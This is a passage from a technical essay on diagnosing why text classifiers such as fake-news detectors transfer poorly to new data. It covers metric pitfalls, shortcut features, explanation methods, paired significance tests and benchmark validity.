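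Some of the extra false positives might also have occurred because world news is harder to recognise as real. Verma did not train a reference classifier for the topic split, but the random-split classifier is a rough substitute because its training data include every subject. About 1,940 of the real articles in its test set should be world news. Even if all 24 of its false positives were among them, its false-positive rate on world news would be only 1.2%, far below 5.5%. World news is therefore not inherently hard for this type of classifier. However, the random-split classifier may have done well by using a shortcut, since foreign place names are a good sign of a real article in this collection.

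### Why average precision does not solve the problem

Verma's main evidence for lost discrimination is that average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. To calculate average precision, one ranks the articles from most to least likely to be fake and averages the precision at each fake article in the list. Each of these precision values depends on the class proportions, so the average does too. Verma mistakenly treats it as unaffected by them because it needs no threshold. Elsewhere, Verma gives the average precision of a random ranking as 0.119 for the topic split and 0.436 for another test set, which are their shares of fake examples.

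Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 100 positive and 100 negative cases. When they copied each negative case until there were 99 times as many, ROC-AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. In a similar example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463 when the share of positive cases went from 50% to 5%. The effect disappears only for a perfect ranking, which has an average precision of 1 at any proportion, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) notes.

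A rough estimate suggests that the changed class proportions caused most of the 5.2-point fall in average precision on the topic split. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a ROC-AUC of 0.9872, average precision would be about 0.985 with 46.1% fake articles and about 0.935 with 11.9%. The real scores do not follow these curves exactly. ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy are better evidence that the classifier got worse, but average precision is still fine for comparing two classifiers on the same test set.

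### A stronger model with a worse threshold

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles. It beat the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but did much worse on the topic split.

| Topic split | Linear classifier | DistilBERT | Always "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on held-out articles with the training subjects | 0.9928 | 0.9995 | – |
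| F1 on the test articles | 0.8067 | 0.2592 | 0.213 |
| F1 at the old proportions | 0.9427 | 0.6886 | 0.631 |
| F1 with the best threshold | 0.8887 | 0.8023 | – |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9475 | 0.6131 | 0.500 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9872 | 0.9654 | 0.500 |

At the old proportions, DistilBERT's F1 of 0.6886 is only about 0.06 higher than the 0.631 from always answering "fake". DistilBERT found 99.9% of the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones as fake, a one-sided failure like that of the Urdu classifier Haroon tested.

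DistilBERT ranked the articles much better than it classified them. With the best threshold, F1 would have been 0.8023, so most of the drop in F1 came from the threshold. It still ranked them worse than the linear classifier did, scoring a real article above a fake one in 3.5% of real-fake pairs, compared with 1.3%. From F1 alone, a developer would conclude that DistilBERT had learned almost nothing useful for the new subjects. ROC-AUC alone would not show that the model was unusable at its existing threshold.

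Fine-tuning involves random choices, so Verma repeated it with five random seeds. F1 on the topic split averaged 0.2575, with a standard deviation of 0.0235, and all five versions had a lower average precision than the linear classifier. In-domain F1 averaged 0.9999, so the poor performance on the topic split could not be seen from in-domain F1 alone.

Verma takes the result as evidence that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. This may be right, but the experiment covers only one model with one set of training settings. DistilBERT's input also included punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear classifier. Verma argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of a publisher's house style, so it could also have given DistilBERT another shortcut.

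### The time split

In the time split, the classifiers were trained on older articles and tested on newer ones. The linear classifier's F1 score was 0.9774 on the newer articles, compared with 0.8067 on the new subjects in the topic split. Class proportions cannot explain this 17-point difference, because 11.3% of the test articles in the time split were fake, about the same as in the topic split.

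The time split is also close to pure label shift. The linear classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.9993 and its balanced accuracy was 0.9918, both nearly unchanged from the random split. Its F1 fell by 1.3 points, and prior matching brought it back to 0.9914. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9922.

The classifiers passed this test by recognizing the publishers' house styles, not by judging whether the articles were true. The publishers kept those styles over the period, so the shortcut kept working, as the Usenet headers did in the date-based split of 20 Newsgroups.

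### Transfer to LIAR

To test the classifiers on different sources, Verma trained them on the whole ISOT corpus and applied them to LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated for truthfulness. Verma counted statements rated "pants on fire", "false" or "barely true" as fake, and these made up 43.6% of the 1,267 statements in the test set.

The ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the main linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. With a test set of this size, the margin of error is about 0.03, so all three probably did slightly better than chance. But all three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be correct 56.4% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the main linear classifier.

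The test that Verma calls decisive shows that a classifier with 99% accuracy on ISOT is useless for checking political statements, but it is weak evidence about why. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so a classifier that had learned intended features of full-length articles could fail on single sentences because they contain so few of those features. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the text's length as well as its source. To rule out empty inputs, Verma checked that every statement contained at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, but one term gives a classifier little information.

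The label also changes meaning. In ISOT, "fake" describes the publisher, while in LIAR it describes a single claim. An accurate Reuters report can quote a senator's false statement word for word.

Some of these statements may also be impossible to judge from the text alone. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, found LIAR entries such as "On banning earmarks", which makes no claim. They then collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements, and three people judged whether each contained enough information to check. They classified 449 as impossible to evaluate and another 581 as hard.

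A reference classifier would show how much this matters. Verma did not train one, but others have trained classifiers on LIAR itself. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, split the ratings into real and fake as Verma did. Their most accurate classifier, a linear one that used single words, was 62.4% accurate. The language models that Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned got between 61% and 67%. In the original LIAR paper, *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), a neural network that used only the text chose the correct rating out of six 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating.

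With 62.4% as the reference score, the linear classifier's transfer gap of about 47 points consists of a 10-point shortfall from the reference and a 37-point difference in difficulty. Even a classifier trained on the right kind of data beats the constant answer by only six points, so the test makes it hard to tell whether a classifier uses a shortcut.

The reference score may partly result from shortcuts. Pelrine and colleagues applied a language model trained on LIAR to their newer statements, and it did better on those that people had judged impossible to evaluate than on those with enough information. They suspect that it relied on patterns specific to this kind of data. If so, a model using only the intended features would score below 62% on LIAR, leaving even less room for a useful comparison.

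A better test of the ISOT classifiers would use full-length articles. Verma suggests NELA-GT, a large collection of news articles, but its labels also describe the publisher. Verma also suggests collecting true and false articles from the same outlet, for example by including articles it later retracted or corrected. House style would then no longer predict the label, while length and genre could stay much the same.

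## Finding the cause of a low transfer score

After accounting for class proportions and the threshold, there are still at least seven possible causes of a low transfer score, and only one of them is a shortcut.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | Adding or removing the suspected feature changes the predictions, even in the original domain |
| Concept shift | People who apply the original definition disagree with the new labels, mostly in the same direction |
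| Unfamiliar vocabulary | Errors cluster in documents with few words from the training data |
| Harder examples | A reference classifier and human readers also do badly |
| Label noise | People disagree with the new labels in no consistent direction, and a reference classifier does badly |
| Reversed label codes | ROC-AUC is far below 0.5, and swapping the two answers gives a good score |
| Preprocessing or truncation | The text that reaches the classifier lacks important parts, and restoring them raises the score |

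Reversed codes and missing text are the quickest causes to check, because it takes only a few minutes to calculate ROC-AUC and read ten documents exactly as the classifier receives them. A low score can have several causes at once.

Concept shift is harder to recognise, but statistical methods can help. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes comparing a model's errors only on the kinds of input that occur in both domains. If the model does worse on those in the new domain, the relation between input and label has probably changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a search for the smallest set of features that a model must treat differently to recover its performance. Someone still has to interpret the result, because a shortcut that stops working also changes how a feature relates to the label. A shortcut would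 be likely if the search returned header words, whereas the label might have changed its meaning if it returned "atheist".

### The collapse on Urdu news

The Urdu classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind Urdu, for example, labelled nearly every article in a second collection as fake. Haroon attributes this to article length, because the fake articles in the training collection are much longer than the real ones.

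The published results make several other explanations unlikely. A reference classifier trained on the second collection has a macro F1 of 0.954 on that collection, so the articles there are not especially hard and their labels cannot be very noisy. A model trained on the second collection scores 0.771 on the first, and it would have scored far below 0.5 if the label codes were reversed in one of them. Fake and real articles in the second collection are about equally long, so this model must have learned something other than length that works in both collections, although that could be an artefact they share.

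Truncation is also an unlikely cause. The model receives only the first 256 tokens of an article, but an average article in the second collection has about 210, assuming the first collection's rate of about 1.3 tokens per word. A badly placed threshold is still possible. The model may rank the articles fairly well, as DistilBERT did on Verma's topic split, but Haroon does not report the ROC-AUC needed to check this.

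The article lengths fit Haroon's explanation. Ninety percent of the training articles have at most 193 tokens, and the average article in the second collection is longer than that. Most training articles that long were presumably fake.

An earlier study found the same pattern on test sets other than Haroon's second collection. In *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Ax-to-Grind Urdu and GPT-4o paraphrases of its articles. They tested it on two collections of longer articles, and it labelled most of the real ones fake. In one of these collections, the real articles are longer than the fake ones. Ali and colleagues also attribute the collapse to length, but they did not test this by changing the length of any article.

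Long articles share other features besides length, however. In *Ax-to-Grind Urdu*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that they took the real items in the training collection from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake ones from other websites, crowdsourcing, and the captions of fake videos and images. Ali and colleagues describe the items as headlines. If the real items are mostly headlines and many of the fake ones contain ordinary article prose, the model may have learned to treat prose as a sign that an item is fake. Every article in Haroon's second collection combines a headline with body text, so a model following this rule would also label nearly all of them fake.

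### The missing length experiment

Haroon's only experiment on length capped texts in the first collection at 50 words, which barely lowered the in-domain score. Haroon considers this consistent with the length explanation, because the first 50 words still contain useful content. But a large drop would also have been consistent with it, so neither result would have been strong evidence against that explanation. The small drop fits the prose explanation at least as well, since 50 words are usually enough to tell a headline from an article.

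Running the capped model on the second collection, with those articles also cut to 50 words, would have been a good test of whether length caused the original collapse. If the model had then labelled about half of the articles fake, and most of those labels had been correct, length would be a convincing explanation.

Another collapse would be harder to interpret, because article length would still be a clue. Training articles that reach the 50-word limit are more likely to be fake, and nearly every article in the second collection would reach it. A cap of about 15 words would remove most of this clue, because most articles in both classes should be at least that long.

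Haroon could also test whether the model relies on length or on article prose without retraining it. Joining five real headlines makes a long text without article prose, while the first 30 words of an article's body make a short text with it. If the model labels the joined headlines fake and the short excerpts real, it probably relies on length. The opposite labels would suggest that it relies on prose.

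### Scores that cannot both be right

Haroon's macro F1 of 0.005 for the collapsed model should be about 0.34. The published accuracy of 0.501 is enough to rule out the lower figure under the usual formula for macro F1, which *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (2022) also uses for this task. Suppose the classes are equally large, accuracy is exactly one half, and *d* is the difference in recall between the classes. Then

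macro F1 = (2 − *d*²)/(4 − *d*²)

A classifier that is right half the time on balanced data has a macro F1 of 1/2 when recall is the same for both classes, and 1/3 when it always gives the same answer. It cannot score below 1/3. The less common formula for macro F1 does not explain a lower score either, since it gives 0.334 for Haroon's published precision of 0.250 and recall of 0.501.

The figure does fit the F1 of the class that the model rarely predicted. It labelled 38 articles real, and an accuracy of 0.501 implies that about 17 of those labels were correct. With 6,677 real articles in the collection, their F1 is

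2 × 17/(38 + 6,677) ≈ 0.005

Haroon argues that a score of 0.005, so far below 0.5, is possible only if the model has learned a single rule that ignores meaning. But any model that gives almost the same answer every time would get the corrected score, whatever the cause.

Two of Haroon's English results have the same problem, possibly because the label codes were reversed. A model trained on WELFake, a large collection of news articles, and tested on ISOT has a reported macro F1 of 0.006 and an accuracy of 0.500. A model trained on ISOT and tested on WELFake has a reported macro F1 of 0.251 and an accuracy of 0.501. If the F1 scores are right and the accuracies are wrong, swapping each model's predicted labels would give macro F1 scores of about 0.99 and 0.75.

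The number of duplicates is a clue. The collection's page, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, lists 35,028 real and 37,106 fake articles and gives the label codes as 0 for fake and 1 for real. After removing duplicates and empty entries, Haroon had 34,791 articles coded 0 and 28,330 coded 1.

| | Real articles removed | Fake articles removed |
|---|---|---|
| If the codes are as described | 6,698 | 2,315 |
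| If the codes are reversed | 237 | 8,776 |

WELFake combines four older collections, including one called "Reuters", which may be ISOT. In ISOT, Verma counted 225 duplicate texts among the real articles and 6,026 among the fake ones. Reversed label codes fit this pattern much better. The evidence is only circumstantial, and Haroon instead blames publishers' styles and differences in length. The confusion matrices would show whether the models gave the same answer every time or reversed answers.

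Length is a weak explanation for the English results. Articles average 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT, so the 256-token input limit would have cut most of them to the same length.

Haroon also reports that a model trained to detect irony in tweets did far worse on longer forum posts, and again suspects that length was the cause. But ironic and other tweets both average about 14 words, so the model could not have learned to tell them apart by average length. The result is also doubtful, because the paper gives a macro F1 of 0.004 in one place and says in another that a technical error prevented the test.

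### Changing the suspected feature

A developer can test whether a classifier uses a particular feature by adding or removing only that feature in a document and comparing the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images that lacked the suspected feature and that the model had not assigned to the class associated with it, added the feature, and calculated the share that switched to that class. They considered a model reliant on the feature if the share was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1.

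Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did a similar test with film reviews. They planted one actor's name in positive training reviews and another's in negative ones, affecting 0.3% of the training data, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2. They then swapped the actors' names in about 10,000 test reviews and measured accuracy:

| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
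|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

A developer could do the same with the newsgroup classifier by adding an "NNTP-Posting-Host" line to Christianity messages. Any unusual line might change some predictions, so the test needs a control, such as adding a line of the same length that is equally common in both classes.

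Such a test shows that the classifier uses the feature, but not how much of the transfer gap the feature causes, which also depends on how often the feature occurs. A name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews can raise in-domain accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so its absence from a new domain could not explain a gap of 30 points.

Retraining without the feature gives more direct evidence about the gap. For example, the cleaned newsgroup classifier did better on the web pages, so the removed features accounted for at least some of the loss there. If retraining doesn't help, the feature may still have been harmful, because the new classifier may rely on another shortcut instead. ISOT, for instance, stayed easy to classify after Verma deleted the most heavily weighted words.

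An artefact-only classifier can show that the artefacts are enough to predict the in-domain labels, but the original classifier may not use those artefacts. For Haroon's data, a classifier that receives only the number of words would show how much of the in-domain accuracy could come from length. The developer could then check whether the language model makes mistakes on the same articles as this classifier, such as long real ones and short fake ones.

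### UNMASK

These tests require a suspected shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for suspected shortcuts and the tests. Their main task was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

First, a language model examines training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The program then keeps the patterns that have a statistically significant association with a label in two separate parts of the training data.

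The program then checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still applies. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. If the rewrites lower the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum, the program concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

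| Task | Classifier | Patterns considered | Patterns used by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Sentiment, IMDB film reviews | BERT | 8 | 0 |

BERT and RoBERTa had the same training data for the inference task, so the data alone could not show which shortcuts each would use. For example, when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of one label were ten times higher, but neither classifier used this pattern.

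The patterns for sentiment were words strongly associated with favourable or unfavourable reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected none of them to count as shortcuts, because sentiment words are relevant to the task. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it does not show that BERT ignored them, because the rewrites preserved each review's sentiment and BERT could still rely on the remaining or substituted words. The result also comes from only one training run for each dataset.

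For the inference task, Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the classifiers to rely less on the confirmed patterns, then tested them on HANS, a dataset designed to expose classifiers that treat two sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. With the most effective method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on the original task fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points. The patterns therefore probably contributed to BERT's low score on HANS.

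The program can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. It would miss a topic or a writing style, including most of the house style that distinguishes ISOT's publishers. It could detect article length, but shortening an article also removes content. If several patterns occur in the same example, the program usually removes them together, so the measured effect may exaggerate each one's importance.

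### Shortcuts that explanations miss

Explanations of individual predictions can also suggest causes, as LIME's did for the newsgroup classifier. But a developer who explains only the errors on the related-domain test set may miss the cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influence the prediction, could not show the patch in those pictures because it wasn't there.

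In a related-domain test, the artefact a classifier relies on is normally missing from the documents, so explanations of its errors cannot show it. For example, if a web page doesn't contain "Posting", an explanation of its classification cannot list that word, even if its absence led to the error. The developer should therefore also explain predictions on in-domain documents, where the artefact is present.

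Explanation methods can miss a shortcut that a model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in three text collections so that a single word or a pair of words determined the label. They checked that the trained models followed these words almost perfectly, then measured how often each explanation method ranked them as the most important. For BERT, one gradient-based method found at least 99% of the planted words in seven of nine tests and 87% in the worst. Another method, integrated gradients, found only 10% in one test with one choice of settings. LIME found 98% or more of single words at its best settings, but between 59% and 88% when the shortcut required two words.

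No method was reliable for every model. The gradient-based method that did very well on BERT found only about half of the planted words in most tests on an older type of neural network. Bastings and colleagues suggest planting a shortcut of the suspected type and choosing a method that finds it. They also point out that highlighting words is poorly suited to finding more abstract shortcuts. For example, a reader could not tell from a list of important words that Haroon's model relied on length.

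People may also fail to recognise a shortcut that an explanation does show. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate image classifiers for dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants gave the classifiers that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 if they saw explanations and 4 if they saw only the predictions. With a warning, only one of the three explanation methods led participants to reject these classifiers, with a median rating of 2. That method measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance.

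The crowd workers who examined the newsgroup classifier did better without any warning, probably because "Posting" and "Host" are visible words with no connection to religion. Adebayo and colleagues found that a blurred background was much harder to detect than a visible tag or stripe. They tested only images, so the results may differ for text.

In these tests, several methods also gave false alarms, highlighting a hospital tag on X-rays even when the model did not rely on it. Adding the tag to other X-rays showed which models relied on it, because only those models changed most of their predictions.

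## Comparing classifiers by their transfer scores

Wrong labels and hard examples lower the transfer score of every classifier tested on the same documents. A shortcut that fails hurts only the classifiers that use it, which is why *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* calls shortcut failure "selective". The difference between two classifiers' scores can therefore reveal more about shortcuts than either score alone.

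For wrong labels, we can calculate how much cancels. Suppose a share *e* of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random. A classifier that is really right with probability *a* then scores *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), and the measured difference between two classifiers is

(*a* − *b*)(1 − 2*e*)

If 5.5% of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example, a classifier that is really right 90% of the time scores 4.4 points too low, but its lead over one that is right 80% of the time shrinks only from 10 points to 8.9. This holds only if the errors are random. If the wrong labels follow a shortcut, they raise the score of a classifier that uses it.

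### When the comparison is unfair

Some difficulties affect one classifier more than the other. For example, a long menu at the top of a web page hurts a language model with a 256-token limit more than a word-based classifier that processes the whole page. The developer can cut every page to the same length for both and see whether the ranking changes. Unfamiliar vocabulary hurts the word-based classifier more, because it ignores words that were absent from its training data, while a pretrained model's pretraining text included most of them.

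Pretraining also makes published rankings hard to interpret. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that recent methods for improving transfer start from models pretrained on web-scale data. Benchmark scores have risen sharply, but it is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains.

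Comparisons are easiest to interpret when the classifiers differ in only one respect. The original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers, whose ranking reversed on the web pages, differed only in their training features. DistilBERT also fell behind the linear model on Verma's topic split, but those two differed in design, pretraining and input, so the reason is less certain. If two classifiers rely equally on the same shortcut, comparing them won't reveal it.

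### A paired test of the difference

Suppose classifiers A and B label the same 400 web pages, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 230 | 26 |
| **A wrong** | 48 | 96 |

A is right on 256 pages (64.0%) and B on 278 (69.5%). The 326 pages where both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. On the other 74, B is right 48 times and A 26 times. If the classifiers were equally accurate in this domain, each of these pages would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

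(48 − 26)²/(48 + 26) = 6.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If each disagreement is treated as a fair coin toss, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven is between 1% and 2%. The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than about 25 disagreements, so the developer should then use the exact calculation.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If A and B had labelled separate samples of 400 pages, the margin of error for the difference would be 6.5 points, more than the observed 5.5. For the same pages, it is

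1.96 √(26 + 48 − (48 − 26)²/400)/400 = 4.2 points

Ribeiro and colleagues give only the accuracies of the two newsgroup classifiers, but these are enough to put a lower bound on McNemar's statistic. The original classifier was right on about 939 of the 1,638 web pages and the cleaned one on about 1,130. They disagreed on at most about 1,207 pages, the total if they never misclassified the same page. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 191²/1,207, or about 30.

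The test assumes that pages are independent. If each website contributed many pages, the developer should instead bootstrap the difference by resampling whole websites, which also works for ROC-AUC and F1. Comparing many classifiers can also produce significant differences by chance. If ten classifiers were equally good, about two of their 45 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

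### Why training must be repeated

McNemar's test compares two trained classifiers. It cannot show that one training method is better than another, because retraining with a different random seed could reverse the result.

Transfer scores can vary much more between runs than in-domain scores do. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks to recognise tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Among models with 95% in-domain accuracy, transfer accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Transfer accuracy still varied widely when they averaged each model over ten training runs. For an example with text, Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, cite a study in which BERT models that differed only in their random seed had similar in-domain scores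 but very different scores on HANS.

Five runs of each method may be too few to compare the methods. If transfer accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 7 points with five runs of each method and about 3 points with twenty. A developer who only needs to choose between two classifiers that are already trained can skip the repeated runs, because that choice doesn't depend on how the methods perform on average.

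### Forests with the same validation score

A simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that classifiers with equal in-domain scores can transfer differently even when they have the same design and training data. The researchers used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and the classifiers had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers added ten artificial features to each collection. Each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data.

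A rule that uses one of these features is right only 55% of the time on the validation data. But if all ten are more common in the same class and occur independently, counting them gives an accuracy of about 68%. The count does not help predict the class on the test data.

Ribeiro and colleagues then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 trees, until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. With 320 validation reviews, each review changes accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, so both forests in a pair must have classified the same number correctly.

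Because they searched for such pairs, the experiment does not show how common the pairs are. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. If two forests disagree on 100 of the 400 test reviews, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so a long enough search will find gaps of that size between equally good forests.

A simulated user saw explanations of some validation predictions, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Across 800 runs, LIME explanations were a good guide to which forest would do better on the test data. The explanations contained no information about the test reviews, so at least some of the differences in test performance came from how much each forest relied on the artificial features, not from luck.

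### When in-domain and transfer accuracy rise together

Such reversals seem to conflict with a well-known result. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and found that those with higher in-domain accuracy usually had higher transfer accuracy too. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2). On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line:

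| Training data | Test data | Models | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of objects | A new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from another source | 949 | 99.1% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 88.1% |
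| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 53.6% |

Using a larger model, training for longer or adding data from the same source moved models along the line relating accuracy in the original domain to accuracy in the new one, but not off it. This line was usually below the line of equal accuracy, so models were less accurate in the new domain, but by a predictable amount. Pretrained models stayed on the same line for the satellite images but fell on a different one for the wildlife photos.

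If this held everywhere, a developer could choose the classifier with the best in-domain score and skip the transfer test. But Miller and colleagues' theory of the line does not cover shifts that break a shortcut. They prove that the line appears in a simple model with bell-shaped classes if the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A shift that breaks a shortcut is not random in this sense, because it changes the feature that the classifiers use.

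### Are such benchmarks poor tests of shortcuts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues use the result to assess the benchmarks. If a benchmark's shift broke the shortcuts in its training data, models that relied on them would gain in-domain accuracy and lose transfer accuracy. Yet on many popular benchmarks, ordinary training with no safeguard against shortcuts often gives the highest transfer accuracy. They conclude that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

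Their conditions for exposing a shortcut are necessary and sufficient. The main one is that the shortcut's link with the label reverses or becomes weak enough. When the conditions hold, the line disappears. Stanford HAI summarises the practical advice as preferring benchmarks without the line and not averaging results over datasets, since the average can hide important differences.

Averaging within a dataset can hide them too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They used these records to find the subsets mentioned earlier, on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse, and checked each subset on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation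 of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments, online comments labelled toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Sketches of objects, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. It stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues take the near-zero result as evidence that their method doesn't simply pick out difficult or mislabelled examples.

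That control does not conclusively rule out an effect from mislabelled examples. A more accurate model is more likely to give the true answer, so it will be marked wrong more often on mislabelled examples. This alone would produce a negative correlation. Examples that nearly every model gets wrong can't show the effect, because the models' scores on them hardly differ. Wrong labels can't make up most of a 55,000-image subset, but they could contribute to its negative correlation. Finding out would require checking the labels of a sample. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that pooling often creates the positive trend, but in the published version they claim only that it can.

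### What the compared models have in common

A positive correlation can also appear when a test does break a shortcut, depending on which models are compared. Suppose every model classifies some messages by the header and the rest by the vocabulary. The header indicates the correct class 90% of the time in the newsgroups but 50% of the time on web pages, while the vocabulary is equally reliable in both.

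| What differs between the models | Newsgroup accuracy | Web page accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with vocabulary, from 70% to 90% right (all use the header for 40% of messages) | Rises from 78% to 90% | Rises from 62% to 74% |
| Use of the header, from 20% to 60% of messages (all are 77.5% right with vocabulary) | Rises from 80% to 85% | Falls from 72% to 61% |

In the first row, the two accuracies rise together even though every model loses 16 points because of the shortcut. The line therefore shows only that the models rely on the shortcut to a similar degree, or that other differences between them matter more.

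Experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region predicted the object, then tested them on images without this added link. When the training labels were correct, models that did better in-domain also did better on the test images. The correlation became negative only when the researchers added many wrong labels and trained the models until they had memorised those labels. It stayed positive if training stopped earlier. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the shortcut alone was not enough to reverse the correlation. Their results could still be compatible with the conditions of Salaudeen and colleagues if the link between region and object did not weaken enough in the test images.

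The choice of models can also hide a negative correlation. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of existing networks on the tissue samples for which Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend. They saved a version after each of ten passes through the training data. For most networks, later versions had slightly higher in-domain accuracy and lower transfer accuracy. This pattern disappeared when they plotted only the final versions of all the networks together.

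They found negative correlations between in-domain and transfer accuracy on four of five other datasets. In one of these, a small BERT model assigned abstracts of scientific papers to 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. The versions of the model with the best in-domain accuracy did not have the best transfer accuracy.

Teney and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of keeping only the model with the highest in-domain score. Spawrious, which introduced a dog-breed benchmark, reported no correlation between in-domain and transfer accuracy, but all its models had been tuned for in-domain accuracy and scored 98–99%. A developer who suspects a shortcut should keep some earlier versions of the model and some models with slightly lower in-domain scores, and choose among them on a separate tuning domain.

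### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even tests designed to expose shortcuts can rank different methods first. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Waterbirds has pictures of two types of bird against two types of background. This makes four groups, and a method's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

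Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

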